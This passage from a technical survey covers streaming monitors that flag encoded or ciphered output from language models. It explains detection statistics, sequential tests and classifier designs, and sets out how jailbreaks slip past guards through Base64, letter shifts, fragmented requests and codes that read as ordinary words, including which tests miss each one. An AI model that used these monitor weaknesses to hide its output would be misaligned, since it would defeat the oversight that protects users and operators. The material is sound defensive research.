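where pᵢ is the letter's usual share of English text. The shifted soup sentence contains no e, t or a, which together make up about 30% of English. If letters were independent, 12 of them would include none of the three about once in 70 tries, so a text this short is suspicious but doesn't justify a flag. A few dozen letters would give much stronger evidence.

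Neither test detects reversed letters, because reversal leaves each letter's count unchanged. Reversal does change letter pairs, since "th" becomes "ht", but there are 676 possible pairs and a short text contains few of them. In *Classifying World War II Era Ciphers with Machine Learning* (2023), a classifier that used pair counts to tell cipher machines apart was right 78.1% of the time with 1,000 characters, 68.5% with 300 and 52.7% with 50. Guessing would have scored about 20%. Telling a cipher from English is easier, so these figures mainly show how quickly pair counts become less useful as the text gets shorter.

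A neural classifier can learn such patterns without a hand-written formula. *CipherSniffer* (Artley and Mehdiyev, 2023) trained several on news summaries of 7 to 443 characters, in plain English and five encodings. The best classifier identified the exact form of 99.0% of test texts and recognised all the plain ones. Its weakest result was 90.7% on fully reversed text, which resembles text with only the letters of each word reversed. Confusing those two forms would not affect a flag that only separates encoded text from plain text. But the researchers had removed every word with a digit or symbol, so the test included no code, formulas or web addresses.

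Some encodings are recognisable from the symbols they use. Binary uses only two, and Morse uses little more than dots, dashes and gaps. For Base64, *Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) requires that the text reach a minimum length and that the share of its characters in the Base64 alphabet exceed a threshold. That alphabet includes every English letter, so plain prose can come close to passing. The system therefore replaces the text with a decoded version only if decoding succeeds.

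Checking whether the decoded text is readable makes the test much stronger. The first 12 characters of the Base64 soup sentence, VGhlIHNvdXAg, decode to "The soup ", including the final space. A random string of that length would decode to nine printable characters only about once in 7,500 tries. For Base64 text, this is probably the best evidence available after so few characters, and it also gives the monitor the decoded text to read. A Base64 image would fail the check, which is useful if the monitor is looking for hidden sentences.

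### Language identification

A language identifier compares a text with profiles of known languages, usually based on short runs of letters, and returns the closest match. A monitor could flag the text if the identifier's confidence is low or the language it returns is unlikely.

Accuracy depends on how many languages the identifier has to distinguish. In *Improved Text Language Identification for the South African Languages* (2017), a classifier given 15 characters picked the right language 93.0% of the time and the right language family 99.2% of the time. *Automatic Language Identification in Texts* (2018), a survey, cites a system with over 90% accuracy on 285 languages from 25 characters. *Language Detection For Short Text Messages In Social Media* (2016) reports that CLD2, a widely used identifier, was designed for longer text, pages of at least 200 characters.

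These figures are for text in one of the languages, but encoded text often isn't in any of them, and many identifiers have no way to report that. *CHALIS* (Tichý and Libovický, 2026) tested four identifiers that always return exactly one language. On English with a space between all the letters, one scored 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the other three scored 0. On leetspeak, all four scored above 0.70, so a monitor that looks for an unexpected language would often miss leetspeak.

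A wrong language label can still be informative. In *Language ID in the Wild*, Caswell, Breiner and colleagues (2020) ran a language identifier over a large sample of the web. Much of the text it labelled Fula, a West African language, consisted of web addresses, and the text it labelled Ilocano, a language of the Philippines, contained vast amounts of garbled JavaScript. A rare-language label on an answer to an English speaker may therefore mean that the text is in no language at all, although the user may also speak the language named.

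### Missed encodings and false alarms

The table shows each test's likely result on several kinds of text, inferred from how the tests work rather than measured. "Letter counts" means comparing the text's letter counts with those of English.

| Text | Characters per token | Perplexity | Letter counts | Language identifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter shift | Flags | Flags | Flags | Unreliable |
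| All letters reversed | Flags | Flags | Misses | Unreliable |
| Words in reverse order | Misses | Flags | Misses | Reports English |
| Rare language in Latin script | Usually passes | Often flags | Often flags | Correct if it knows the language |
| Invented language with regular spelling | Borderline | Flags at first | Varies | Reports a similar language |
| Hash or random key | Flags | Flags | Flags | Unreliable |

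Reversed word order keeps ordinary English vocabulary and loses only the grammar, so only a test sensitive to word order can detect it. An invented language is harder to characterise. If its designer alternates consonants and vowels, as in "Ka mivo len dastu", many of its syllables will also be common fragments of real words. This raises the characters per token, and a language identifier will probably match the text to a real language with similar syllables. Code words that read as ordinary prose can pass every test in the table.

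Rare natural languages mainly cause false alarms, and the script matters more than the number of speakers. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that tokenizers handle rare languages in Latin script well but need far more tokens for many others. The highest figure was for Shan, which needed 19 times as many tokens as English with an older OpenAI tokenizer. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) reports that with GPT-4o's tokenizer, Hindi needs 1.57 times as many tokens as English for the same content, and Santali in its own script needs 13.7 times as many. Differences in text length can't explain a ratio as large as Santali's, so a threshold set on English would almost certainly flag ordinary Santali text.

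Language identifiers can also be less accurate on a dialect when the text is short. *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017) compared identifiers on tweets associated with African-American and with white users. The identifiers did well on messages of ten or more tokens, but on extremely short ones they were 6.6 to 19.7 percentage points less accurate for African-American English.

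Technical text looks encoded because it is dense and irregular. GPT-4o's tokenizer never puts letters and digits in the same token, so the formula for glucose, C6H12O6, takes six tokens for seven characters, or 1.17 characters per token. It also puts at most three digits in a token, so a table of figures rarely rises above the threshold. A hash, a string of digits and letters that identifies a file, is close to random by design, so even a perfect language model would give it a high perplexity. *Lessons from Defending Gemini* lists code, web addresses and mathematics as naturally high in perplexity and says that one threshold is unlikely to suit every topic. A monitor could skip code blocks and tables, but it would then miss any encoded message inside them.

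Even a low error rate produces many false alarms when encoded answers are rare. Caswell and colleagues give the general formula for precision, the share of flagged items that are correctly flagged:

precision = xr / (xr + (1 − x)f)

where x is the true share of the items sought, r is the share of them that the test catches and f is the false positive rate. If one answer in 1,000 is encoded and a test catches 99% of those while flagging 1% of the rest, precision is about 9%. Ten of every eleven flags would then be on code, tables or other ordinary text.

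### Batches and the cost of waiting

Counting characters and tokens takes almost no computation, so a monitor can update the counts at every token. Perplexity and neural classifiers need a model call. Kavumba and colleagues compare the time of one guard call with the time the main model takes per token. If the guard call is faster, its verdict arrives before the next token would reach the user. A slower guard has to work in batches or delay the text.

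NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming*, part of the documentation for a guard toolkit, suggests three settings. The low-latency setting checks every 50 tokens and repeats 20 tokens of earlier text in each new check. The middle setting checks every 200 tokens and repeats 50. The safety-first setting checks every 300 tokens, repeats 75, and shows the user no text until it has passed the check.

The repeated tokens, or overlap, keep the monitor from missing short encoded passages that are split between batches. Suppose an encoded passage is eight tokens long and a batch ends in the middle of it. Without overlap, each check covers only four encoded tokens, too few to detect with a ten-token window. An overlap of seven tokens guarantees that one check contains the whole passage. In general, a passage of L tokens needs an overlap of L − 1. The monitor should also slide a small window through each batch,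 since eight encoded tokens barely change an average over 200 tokens.

Batches also determine the delay. Yu and colleagues measured 36 milliseconds per call for SentGuard, on answers that averaged 160 tokens in 16 sentences. Pausing the answer to check each sentence would therefore add about 0.58 seconds in total. With SentGuard's hidden buffer, only the final check adds a delay, if the model takes at least 36 milliseconds to write each sentence.

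Choosing between a 10-token and a 100-token window mostly means weighing earlier action against fewer false alarms. At the rates measured on the speech, a 10-token window triggers a flag after about 15 characters of letter-shifted text, the length of a short sentence. A 100-token window needs about 70 encoded tokens, or roughly 145 characters, which is enough for several instructions.

A shorter window allows faster detection but makes the average noisier. If token lengths in plain English have a standard deviation of 2.5 characters, the average of ten tokens has a standard error of 0.79, and the threshold of 2.92 lies about 2.4 standard errors below the plain-text average of 4.79. If the averages follow a normal distribution, about 0.9% of plain windows would fall below the threshold by chance. A 500-token answer contains 50 separate ten-token windows, so more than a third of plain answers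 of that length would trigger at least one false alarm. With 100-token windows, the gap is about 7.5 standard errors and chance alone would almost never trigger the flag, although a table or a block of code still could.

A monitor can use both windows. A signal after ten tokens is enough to justify a reversible step, such as holding back the next few words while a slower test runs. Stopping an answer calls for the longer window or agreement between different tests.

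### What a flag leaves open

Flagging an answer as encoded doesn't reveal what it means. In an example from *Revisiting Unicity Distance* (2024), the ciphertext XYZ could stand for CAT or DOG under different substitutions.

A flag also doesn't show whether the encoding is anticipated or unexplained, because the text can be identical in both cases. *Language Identification with a Reciprocal Rank Classifier* (2021) describes a similar limit in identifying languages. The one-word reply "No" could be English, Spanish or Italian, and a reader needs to know the question to tell which.

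## How should the request and the flag be combined?

A monitor can combine the request and the obfuscation flag by using both to estimate the probability that the answer is encoded. The request sets this probability before the answer begins, and each new token raises or lowers it. If the user has asked for an encoding, the monitor needs fewer tokens to reach the same confidence. The monitor can use this estimate to decide how to read the answer, but judging whether the answer is harmful takes a separate step.

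### Starting odds and token evidence

The calculation is simplest with odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 0.6 gives odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. For a request x and a prefix of t tokens, Bayes' rule gives

log odds(encoded | x, y₁ … yₜ) = log odds(encoded | x) + Σ log [p(yᵢ | encoded) / p(yᵢ | plain)]

The first term on the right depends only on the request. Each term in the sum is a log-likelihood ratio, which compares a token's probability in encoded text with its probability in plain text. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, so a token that contributes 0.5 nats is about 1.65 times as probable in encoded text as in plain text.

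Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 1,000 answers is encoded when the user has not asked for encoding. When the user has asked, 60% are encoded, because the model sometimes declines or fails. Suppose also that each token of encoded text adds 0.5 nats of evidence, and that the monitor concludes the text is encoded when the probability reaches 0.99.

| | Without a request | With a request |
|---|---|---|
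| Starting probability | 0.001 | 0.6 |
| Starting log odds | −6.907 | 0.405 |
| Log odds at 0.99 | 4.595 | 4.595 |
| Evidence needed | 11.502 nats | 4.190 nats |
| Tokens needed | 24 | 9 |

Without a request, 23 tokens supply 11.5 nats, just short of the threshold. The request supplies 7.3 nats, as much as about 15 tokens. Without it, the user would see roughly 30 more characters of letter-shifted text before the monitor reached its conclusion.

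Using the request saves fewer tokens when the encoding is obvious. At 2 nats per token, the monitor needs 6 tokens without the request and 3 with it. The request therefore helps most with text that looks only slightly odd, such as an invented language with regular spelling.

The token ratios should also depend on the request, so a fuller version of the formula above uses p(yᵢ | encoded, x) and p(yᵢ | plain, x). If a chemistry student asks for a list of sugars, strings like C6H12O6 are likely in a plain answer, so they are weak evidence of encoding. If a user asks for Base64, the monitor can compare the text with Base64 in particular instead of with every encoding at once.

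### Why the sum overstates confidence

Adding the ratios is correct only if the tokens are independent once the form is known, but tokens in real text depend on each other. If an ordinary answer includes a hash, the hash explains all of its odd tokens, yet adding their ratios treats each one as new evidence. Adding the scores of overlapping windows makes this worse, because when a ten-token window moves one token at a time, most tokens are counted ten times.

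Suppose half of the 0.5 nats of evidence counted for each token repeats evidence from earlier tokens. After 24 tokens without a request, the monitor reports a probability of 0.99, but the correct value is 0.29. With a request, it reports 0.99 after 9 tokens, when the correct value is 0.93. The error is larger without a request because the monitor then needs more tokens to reach 0.99.

An exact calculation replaces p(yᵢ | form) with p(yᵢ | earlier tokens, form), so that each token adds only the evidence that earlier tokens did not provide. This requires one language model of plain text and another of encoded text, and the second is hard to build because there are so many encodings. A simpler correction is to multiply the sum by a factor below 1, fitted on labelled answers so that 99% of the answers scored at 0.99 are encoded.

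The same difficulty arises whenever researchers add up evidence from text. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) estimates how many tokens it takes to tell a stronger language model from a weaker one. It first assumes that samples are independent, then relaxes this to a milder assumption common in work on language. The paper acknowledges that words can depend on others arbitrarily far away, which violates these assumptions.

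Some guards set separate thresholds for the request and the answer. *PGuard* (2026), a streaming guard for models that handle text and images, classifies the request before the answer begins, then scores the answer at every token or every few tokens. Its developers calibrate each stage's threshold separately. This avoids the inflated total that can come from adding the two scores, but a fixed answer threshold can't drop when the request makes an encoded answer likely.

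### Wald's sequential test

This kind of stopping rule is a sequential test, which Wald (1945) defined in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* as a procedure that decides after each observation whether to accept the hypothesis, reject it, or take another observation. His best-known test multiplies the likelihood ratios and stops when the product λ reaches a lower boundary A or an upper boundary B. A monitor using this test would classify the answer as "plain" at A and "encoded" at B.

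The boundaries limit the errors. Let α be the probability of calling plain text encoded, and β the probability of calling encoded text plain. Then

α ≤ (1 − β) / B and β ≤ A(1 − α)

A boundary of B = 100 therefore keeps the false positive rate at or below 1%, however long the test runs.

A monitor that stops at a fixed probability is running the same test with boundaries that depend on the request. Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, derives the relation, which here becomes

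B = (odds at the stopping probability) / (starting odds)

B is 99/1.5 = 66 with a request and 99 × 999 = 98,901 without one. The monitor may therefore wrongly flag up to 1.5% of plain answers to requests for encoding, but at most about 1 in 100,000 plain answers to other requests. This difference is intended, because at most about 1 in 100 flags should be wrong in either case. However, a user whose harmless message looks like a request for a cipher faces a much higher chance of a false alarm.

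Wald and Wolfowitz later proved that no other test with error rates as low as those of Wald's test needs fewer observations on average. Lehmann gives the example of telling a success rate of 5% from one of 17%, with error rates of 5% and 10%. A test with a fixed number of observations needs 57, while Wald's test needs about 30 on average.

A sequential test can lose its saving in observations when the truth lies between the two hypotheses. To tell 40% from 60% with error rates of 0.5%, a fixed-length test needs 160 observations, but a sequential test needs 170 on average if the true rate is 50%. Source code could delay a monitor in this way because it looks less regular than prose but more regular than a cipher.

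Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* notes that the error limits still hold for dependent observations, such as tokens, although the formulas for the average number of observations do not. The limits do require the correct likelihood ratio, which a monitor does not get by multiplying single-token ratios as if the tokens were independent. The hypotheses must also be simple, meaning that each specifies one complete probability distribution. "Encoded" covers every cipher and invented language, so a monitor has to choose a mixture of them, and the limits then hold on average over that mixture but not necessarily for each encoding in it.

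Wald's test also assumes that one hypothesis is true throughout, but an answer can begin in English and continue in cipher. If a requested answer opens with 12 plain tokens that each contribute −0.5 nats, the monitor needs 21 encoded tokens to reach 0.99 instead of 9. It has to keep checking even after it concludes that the text is plain. The developer can remove the delay by keeping the running total from falling below its starting value, which brings the number back to 9. The total is then no longer a true log odds, and a long plain answer has more chances to trigger a false alarm, so the developer has to set the threshold by testing.

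Guards that score harm during streaming also need a rule for how later text affects earlier evidence. *TRACE* (2026) accumulates risk over the answer, and its tests score a competing guard, Kelp, by the highest harm probability at any token so far. Harmless text after a harmful passage can't lower either score.

### Higher odds of encoding are not higher odds of harm

Bayes' rule also shows how much an encoded form should raise the suspicion of harm:

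odds(harmful | x, encoded) = odds(harmful | x) × p(encoded | x, harmful) / p(encoded | x, harmless)

If the user has asked for Base64, harmful and harmless answers will both usually be in Base64, so the last ratio is close to 1. It may be below 1, because a model that declines harmful requests does so in plain English. If, for example, 2 in 1,000 requests for Base64 lead to harmful answers, a monitor that is 99% certain the answer is in Base64 should still put the probability of harm at about 0.2%.

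For unexplained encoding, the ratio could be well above 1, since a hidden instruction is one possible cause. But a model fault or a misread table of figures can also produce an encoding flag, so the ratio has to be measured.

A request for encoding makes an encoded answer more probable, so the monitor can detect it sooner. It also makes encoding less surprising, so the encoding itself is weaker evidence that something is wrong. A single "suspicion" score that rises with both the request and the flag mixes these two effects. A monitor should keep one probability for encoding, which determines how to read the text, and another for harm, which depends mainly on the decoded content.

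### What to do in each case

The right response also depends on how much harm a mistake would do. In Lehmann's derivation, the boundaries depend on the loss from each kind of wrong decision and from each further observation. Holding back a few words of a harmless answer causes a short delay, while stopping it deprives the user of the whole answer, so the threshold for holding should be much lower. In the illustrative example without a request, the probability of encoding reaches 0.1 after 10 tokens and 0.99 after 24. A monitor could start holding text at 0.1 and release it if the probability falls again. With a request, the probability starts above 0.1, so the monitor can hold the answer from the first token and release any readable English as it passes the usual checks.

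| Requested form | Observed form | Response | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | Continue with the usual harm checks | None unless the form changes |
| Encoded | Plain | Continue, and keep the requested decoder ready | Start decoding if encoded text appears |
| Encoded | Encoded | Hold text back and decode it with the requested method or the key in the conversation | Release it if harmless, stop if harmful, send it to a stronger classifier if decoding fails |
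| Plain | Encoded | Hold text back and send the whole exchange to a stronger classifier | Release it if the classifier finds an ordinary explanation, stop if it stays unreadable |

When a user asks for encoded text but the answer so far is in plain text, there is nothing to decode, and stopping the answer could hide a refusal that the user should see.

When encoded text arrives as requested, the monitor can usually decode the prefix as it grows and pass the words to a harm classifier. It can do this before the user sees the text, with a buffer like the one Yu and colleagues use for unchecked sentences.

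The hardest case is an encoded answer that the user asked for and no available classifier can decode. Stopping it will spoil some harmless games and language projects, but releasing it means showing text that nobody has checked. The choice depends on the product and on what the rest of the conversation is about, so the probability of encoding isn't enough to make it.

Stopping an answer does less harm when it contains unreadable text that nobody asked for. A user who asked a question in English gains little from a string that neither they nor the guard can read. Before the answer is stopped, the stronger classifier should rule out code, tables, file hashes and less common languages. An answer in an encoding other than the one requested should be handled the same way.

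### Three rules for raising an alarm

A simpler monitor might have one alarm and no choice of responses. The table compares three rules for when that alarm should fire.

| Rule | A case it gets right | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Flag alone | A user asks in English how the soup is and receives Base64. The alarm fires. | A chemistry student asks for the formulas of ten sugars and receives them. The alarm fires. |
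| Mismatch between requested and observed form | A student asks for the soup sentence in Base64 for a programming exercise and receives it. The alarm stays silent. | A user asks for an answer in a private code and receives text that the guard can't read. The alarm stays silent. |
| Joint score | A user asks for a letter shift and receives it. The alarm fires after 9 tokens instead of 24, in time to decode the rest. | A user and a model agree on a code made of ordinary words, and the answer reads "The garden is late". The score falls and the alarm stays silent. |

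A rule based on the flag alone is the easiest to build, and misreading the request can't affect it. But the monitor can't use it to choose a decoder. The mismatch rule ignores cases where a user asks for a puzzle and gets one, but it also fires when a model declines to write a cipher.

The joint score in this comparison is the probability of encoding from the odds formula. It fires on every requested cipher that it recognises, including harmless ones, so it is suitable for starting a decoder but not for stopping an answer. It fails on the code of ordinary words because each normal-looking token lowers the probability. If each token lowers the log odds by 0.5 nats, a correct starting probability of 0.6 falls to about 1% after ten tokens. A developer can prevent this by ignoring the token evidence when the conversation has set up a code that is supposed to look ordinary.

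The joint score also depends on a realistic starting probability. If the monitor starts at 0.6 when the true figure is 0.06, then after 9 tokens it reports 0.99 instead of 0.85. The error in log-odds stays fixed, here at 3.2 nats, so the evidence from longer encoded text gradually outweighs it. Even so, the joint score is the best of the three for choosing how to read an answer, because only it allows earlier action after a request and still detects an encoding that nobody asked for.

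### A precedent in multilingual testing

Researchers already compare requested with observed form for a harmless purpose, which is to check whether a model answers in the right language. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, built a benchmark of 7,100 prompts in 15 languages. In some prompts the user writes in a language and implicitly expects an answer in it. In the others, an English prompt explicitly asks for an answer in another language. A language identifier checks each line of the answer, and the main measure is

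line-level pass rate = answers with every line in the right language / all answers

How often models answered in the target language varied widely by model and setting. OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 98.9% of the time when the target was the user's own language and 92.4% when English instructions named another language. For Meta's Llama 3 70B, the rates were 46.0% and 30.3%, mainly because it tended to answer in English. These models are from 2024, but *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) still uses the benchmark, applying it to models that have just seen four worked examples. It describes answering in the wrong language as arguably a more basic failure than doing the task badly.

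Marchisio and colleagues removed prompts that called for code, equations, lists or one-word answers, and applied the language identifier only to lines of more than four words. A live monitor has to handle those prompts and shorter lines too, which makes the comparison harder than in their study.

Working out which form the user wants can be harder than checking the answer. *OLA* (Oh, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 45 of 335 real conversations mixing Korean and English stated the language of the answer. The rest left it to context. A person who asks in Korean for a summary of an English article probably wants Korean, while one who asks in Korean for corrections to an English draft wants English.

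Oh and colleagues built a benchmark from such cases, keeping only prompts on which at least two human annotators agreed about the expected language. Five models chose that language in 57.9% to 85.8% of cases, depending on the model and the setting. They almost always chose it when the prompt named it. The models seemed to rely on surface cues, such as the language of the last word in the prompt. A monitor that inferred the requested form from such cues would make similar mistakes.

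These results also show that a mismatch can often have an innocent cause. When an English question contained Chinese phrases, GPT-5.1 answered in the expected English only 8.8% of the time. A mismatch alarm would have fired on the other 91.2% of answers, although none of them was an attempt to hide anything.

When an English question contained Korean phrases, answers in the wrong language usually started in that language and rarely switched to the right one, so the first sentence was a good predictor of the language of the rest. For editing tasks, the researchers had to separate introductions such as "Here is the revised draft" from the draft itself before checking the language. A monitor likewise has to separate a plain introduction from the cipher that follows it.

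Some mixing of languages is correct. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Confusion Gate*, give the examples of Chinese comments in program code, technical terms such as "Python" and explanations of foreign phrases. Their system therefore uses the model's hidden state to predict which scripts are acceptable for each new token, and blocks other scripts only when they might be chosen. In one model, this cut the share of answers containing unwanted Latin characters from 4.4% to 0.4% on a translation test.

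An encoding monitor could likewise record a set of acceptable forms, so that a request for a programming tutorial allows both prose and code. It could not reuse this system unchanged, because Base64 and letter shifts both use Latin letters and would pass a script check in an English conversation.

The comparison's result also depends on how the tester defines a mismatch. *TLPO* (2026), which trains models to avoid the wrong language, uses two definitions in its experiments. One treats English words in an answer as neutral, and the other counts any English as an error if the target is another language. In *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination*, Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026) tested models on factual questions that followed an irrelevant foreign-language sentence. They recommend separating errors of script from errors of meaning, since an exact-match scorer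 can count both as false answers.

### Scoring harm under two hypotheses

A guard can also use a likelihood ratio to judge harm. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, built such a guard, called LLaDA-Guard, on a model with 8 billion parameters. Most guards read an exchange and predict the word "safe" or "unsafe". LLaDA-Guard measures how plausible the response is, given the prompt, under each label:

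s = log p(response | prompt, unsafe) − log p(response | prompt, safe)

A positive s means that the "unsafe" label explains the response better than the "safe" label does. The guard is built on a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden words from the text on both sides. To estimate s, the guard hides 15% of the response's tokens and compares how well it can restore them under each label. It averages the results over three random choices of hidden tokens.

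The full formula for harm has the same structure as the one for encoding:

log odds(unsafe | prompt, response) = log odds(unsafe) + log [p(prompt | unsafe) / p(prompt | safe)] + s

LLaDA-Guard judges a response using only s. It assumes equal prior odds and leaves out the middle term, which measures how suspicious the prompt is by itself. It still uses the prompt to interpret the response. This division of the evidence is sensible because a dangerous question can receive a harmless answer.

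Lek and colleagues tested whether the design prevents a prompt shortcut, in which a guard bases its verdict on the prompt and ignores the response. They paired each of 250 safe responses once with a safe prompt and once with an unsafe one. Switching to the unsafe prompt raised the rate of "unsafe" verdicts by 6.0 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 30.8 for WildGuard and 42.4 for Qwen3Guard. The rate rose by only 0 and 0.4 points for two guards with separate templates for prompts and responses, so scoring under two hypotheses is not the only remedy.

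On six benchmarks, LLaDA-Guard had an average F1 of 84.9, practically the same as WildGuard's 84.8. F1 combines precision with the share of unsafe items caught. When the same trained model predicted the label directly, its F1 fell by about 4 points on average over five of the benchmarks. This suggests that the scoring method helps, though the training had favoured that method.

LLaDA-Guard's clearer advantage was in calibration, which is how closely a guard's confidence matches how often it is right. The average gap between the two was 8.8 percentage points for LLaDA-Guard, 10.9 for WildGuard and 13.8 for the largest Qwen3Guard. Calibration matters for any monitor that combines probabilities, because an overconfident guard can outweigh all the other evidence.

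Lek and colleagues evaluated the guard on English benchmarks with complete prompts and responses. On a cipher that the model can't read, neither label would help it restore the hidden tokens, so s would probably be close to zero and its sign would mean little. A monitor should therefore decode the answer, where it can, before scoring it. Each score also takes six passes through the model, one for each combination of two labels and three sets of hidden tokens, and a streaming monitor would have to repeat them as the answer grows. This kind of guard is therefore better suited to the occasional check by a stronger classifier than to running on every token.

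## How does a classifier read the request and the unfinished answer together?

A developer can train an exchange classifier to return a harm score instead of writing rules for the requested and observed forms. The classifier learns from labelled examples how the request and the answer affect each other. If an early message defines "mivo" as "soup", the classifier can use that definition when "mivo" appears in the answer, without anyone programming a decoder. However, a single score doesn't show whether the classifier decoded the answer, reacted to its odd appearance or relied on the request alone.

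### Separate classifiers for the request and the answer

Anthropic's earlier system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), checked the request and the answer separately. It is named after its "constitution", a set of plain-language rules about what content is permitted and forbidden. The rules permit explaining school chemistry, for example, but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model uses the rules to write example requests and answers. The researchers then translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples to vary them, and train the classifiers on the results.

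The input classifier reads the request before the model answers. It learned to block dangerous requests, as well as attempts to set up coded communication or to get an answer that nobody could understand without the request. Because the output classifier cannot follow a private code, the system dealt with such codes mainly by stopping users from establishing them. A novelist's request for an invented language could look like an attempt to set up a code. The researchers added pools of harmless requests to the training data to limit false alarms in general.

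The output classifier gives a score at every token, which estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops. The training loss for an answer is

L = λ · L(next token) + Σ BCE(y, pₜ)

where y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if it is not, and pₜ is the prediction after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, equals −log pₜ for a harmful answer and −log(1 − pₜ) for a harmless one. The first term, weighted by λ, trains the classifier to keep predicting ordinary text, which reduces overfitting.

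Early in training, pₜ is the classifier's score at token t. The researchers gradually replace this with the highest score up to that token, because a monitor can't reverse a decision to stop an answer. Training on the highest score matches how the classifier will be used, but it means only one token at a time contributes to learning, which can make training unstable. Making the change gradually, ending three-quarters of the way through training, avoids most of that instability.

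### How much escapes before the stop

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues report a test of how often harmful text reaches the user before the system stops an answer. They used 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, which are requests designed to get round a model's safeguards. The system blocked 96.70% of the attempts. When only the output classifier had caught an attempt, they cut the answer at the token where the classifier's score crossed the threshold. A language model then compared each shortened answer with the answer of a model without safety training, and rated 117 of the shortened answers harmful.

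The researchers report this as a failure rate of 1.17%, or 117 of all 10,000 attempts. That total includes attempts that the input classifier blocked before the user could see any answer, so the percentage of the output classifier's stops that came too late must be higher. The researchers don't report how many answers it stopped, but if it had stopped 1,000, then 11.7% of its stops would have come too late. The 117 failures also don't include the 3.3% of attempts that neither classifier blocked.

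The surrounding software also has to stop the answer once a classifier flags it. In a trial of a prototype, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. At the rate measured on the shifted King speech, 128 tokens would hold about 270 characters of a letter-shift cipher.

The jailbreak attempts in these tests included ciphers, and the researchers had a language model turn encoded answers, such as those in Base64, into plain English before grading them. But the published results combine all types of attack, so they don't show whether the output classifier recognised encoded answers, or how early it did so.

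### One classifier for the whole exchange

Two weaknesses in this design led Cunningham and colleagues to replace it. Attackers could split a harmful request into fragments and scatter them through harmless material, so that the input classifier missed the request but the model could still reassemble it. They could also have the model disguise its answer, sometimes in a way that could be understood only by reading the request. An attacker could combine the two methods to get past both the input and output classifiers.

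The exchange classifier first scores the request alone, as an input classifier would. Once the model starts writing, it scores the answer in batches of tokens, taking the whole conversation into account each time. To avoid repeating work, the classifier saves its computations for text it has already read, a technique called prompt caching. Suppose a conversation has 2,000 tokens and the answer arrives in ten batches of 16. Without caching, the classifier would read the conversation ten times and process about 20,900 tokens in total. Caching reduces the total to 2,160.

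The researchers used one of their standard input classifiers, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, as the exchange classifier without changing it, because they found that these classifiers also worked on exchanges. The training against coded communication may explain this, since a classifier that has learned to recognise when a code is being set up may also recognise when it is being used. The researchers give no comparison with a specially trained version, so training on unfinished encoded answers might improve the classifier further.

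The paper also reports that scattered fragments often become detectable once the model begins to answer, because models tend to reassemble them in ways that resemble the ciphers input classifiers learn to block. The first lines of the answer may therefore reveal a code that wasn't visible in the request. This is the closest the paper comes to describing early recognition of an encoded answer, although it doesn't report how often the fragments become detectable or after how many tokens.

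The observation also suggests that these classifiers respond to the cipher itself, unlike the two open guards that Zhang and colleagues tested. This could help when nobody can decode an answer in time, but it could also make the classifier stop a harmless puzzle. To limit false alarms, the researchers set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chats. Encoded answers are probably rare in ordinary chats, so this rate is a poor measure of how often the classifier would refuse harmless ciphers.

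### A probe that scores every token

The exchange classifier is a separate language model, and running it on every answer is expensive. Cunningham and colleagues therefore also trained a linear probe on the activations of the model that writes the answer. These activations can reflect both the request and the answer so far. At each token t, the probe computes

zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

where ψₜ is the list of activations from all the model's layers, and W and b play the same roles as w and b in the earlier probe formula. The result, called a logit, is the log odds of harm, so a logit of 0 means a probability of 0.5 and a negative logit means that harm is less likely than not.

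During training, the probe averages the logits of the last 16 tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging prevents a single odd token from stopping an answer. If 15 tokens have a logit of −4 and one has a logit of 20, the average is −2.5, so the answer still counts as harmless. Averaging also delays detection. If the logits jump from −4 to 4 when harm begins, a 16-token average reaches zero only after eight harmful tokens. In the researchers' tests, windows of about 16 tokens worked best, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through. When the probe is in use, they replace the window with a running average that gives older tokens progressively less weight, because this requires storing only one number.

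The training labels create another difficulty, because each one applies to a whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges are identical up to the words "Of course, here is the text in base64:". One continues with harmful content and the other with the soup sentence. Let p be the probe's estimate of harm at the end of the shared opening. It must be the same in both, since the text so far is the same. With ordinary binary cross-entropy, the two losses at that point add up to

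−log p − log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 0.5. Training would therefore push the score towards 0.5 even though the opening itself is harmless. A monitor with a low threshold would stop both answers there.

The researchers avoid this by giving each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

L = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

The sum in the first line runs over all positions s in the exchange, and σ turns a logit into a probability. The constant τ, set to 1, controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions where the probe detects no harm get almost no weight, so a low score on a harmless opening adds very little to the sum.

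The table works this out for three invented answers with four scored positions each.

| Answer | Averaged logits | Loss with equal weights | Loss with these weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful only at the end, and the probe detects it | −4, −4, −4, 4 | 3.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmful only at the end, and the probe misses it | −4, −4, −4, −4 | 4.02 | 4.02 |
| Harmless, with a false alarm at the end | −4, −4, −4, 4 | 1.02 | 4.01 |

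With equal weights, the probe incurs a large loss in the first case for correctly treating the opening as harmless. The new weights remove nearly all of that loss. The loss for missing the harm altogether is unchanged, so the probe can't reduce its loss by calling everything harmless. The loss for a false alarm roughly quadruples, which suits streaming because one alarm ends the answer.

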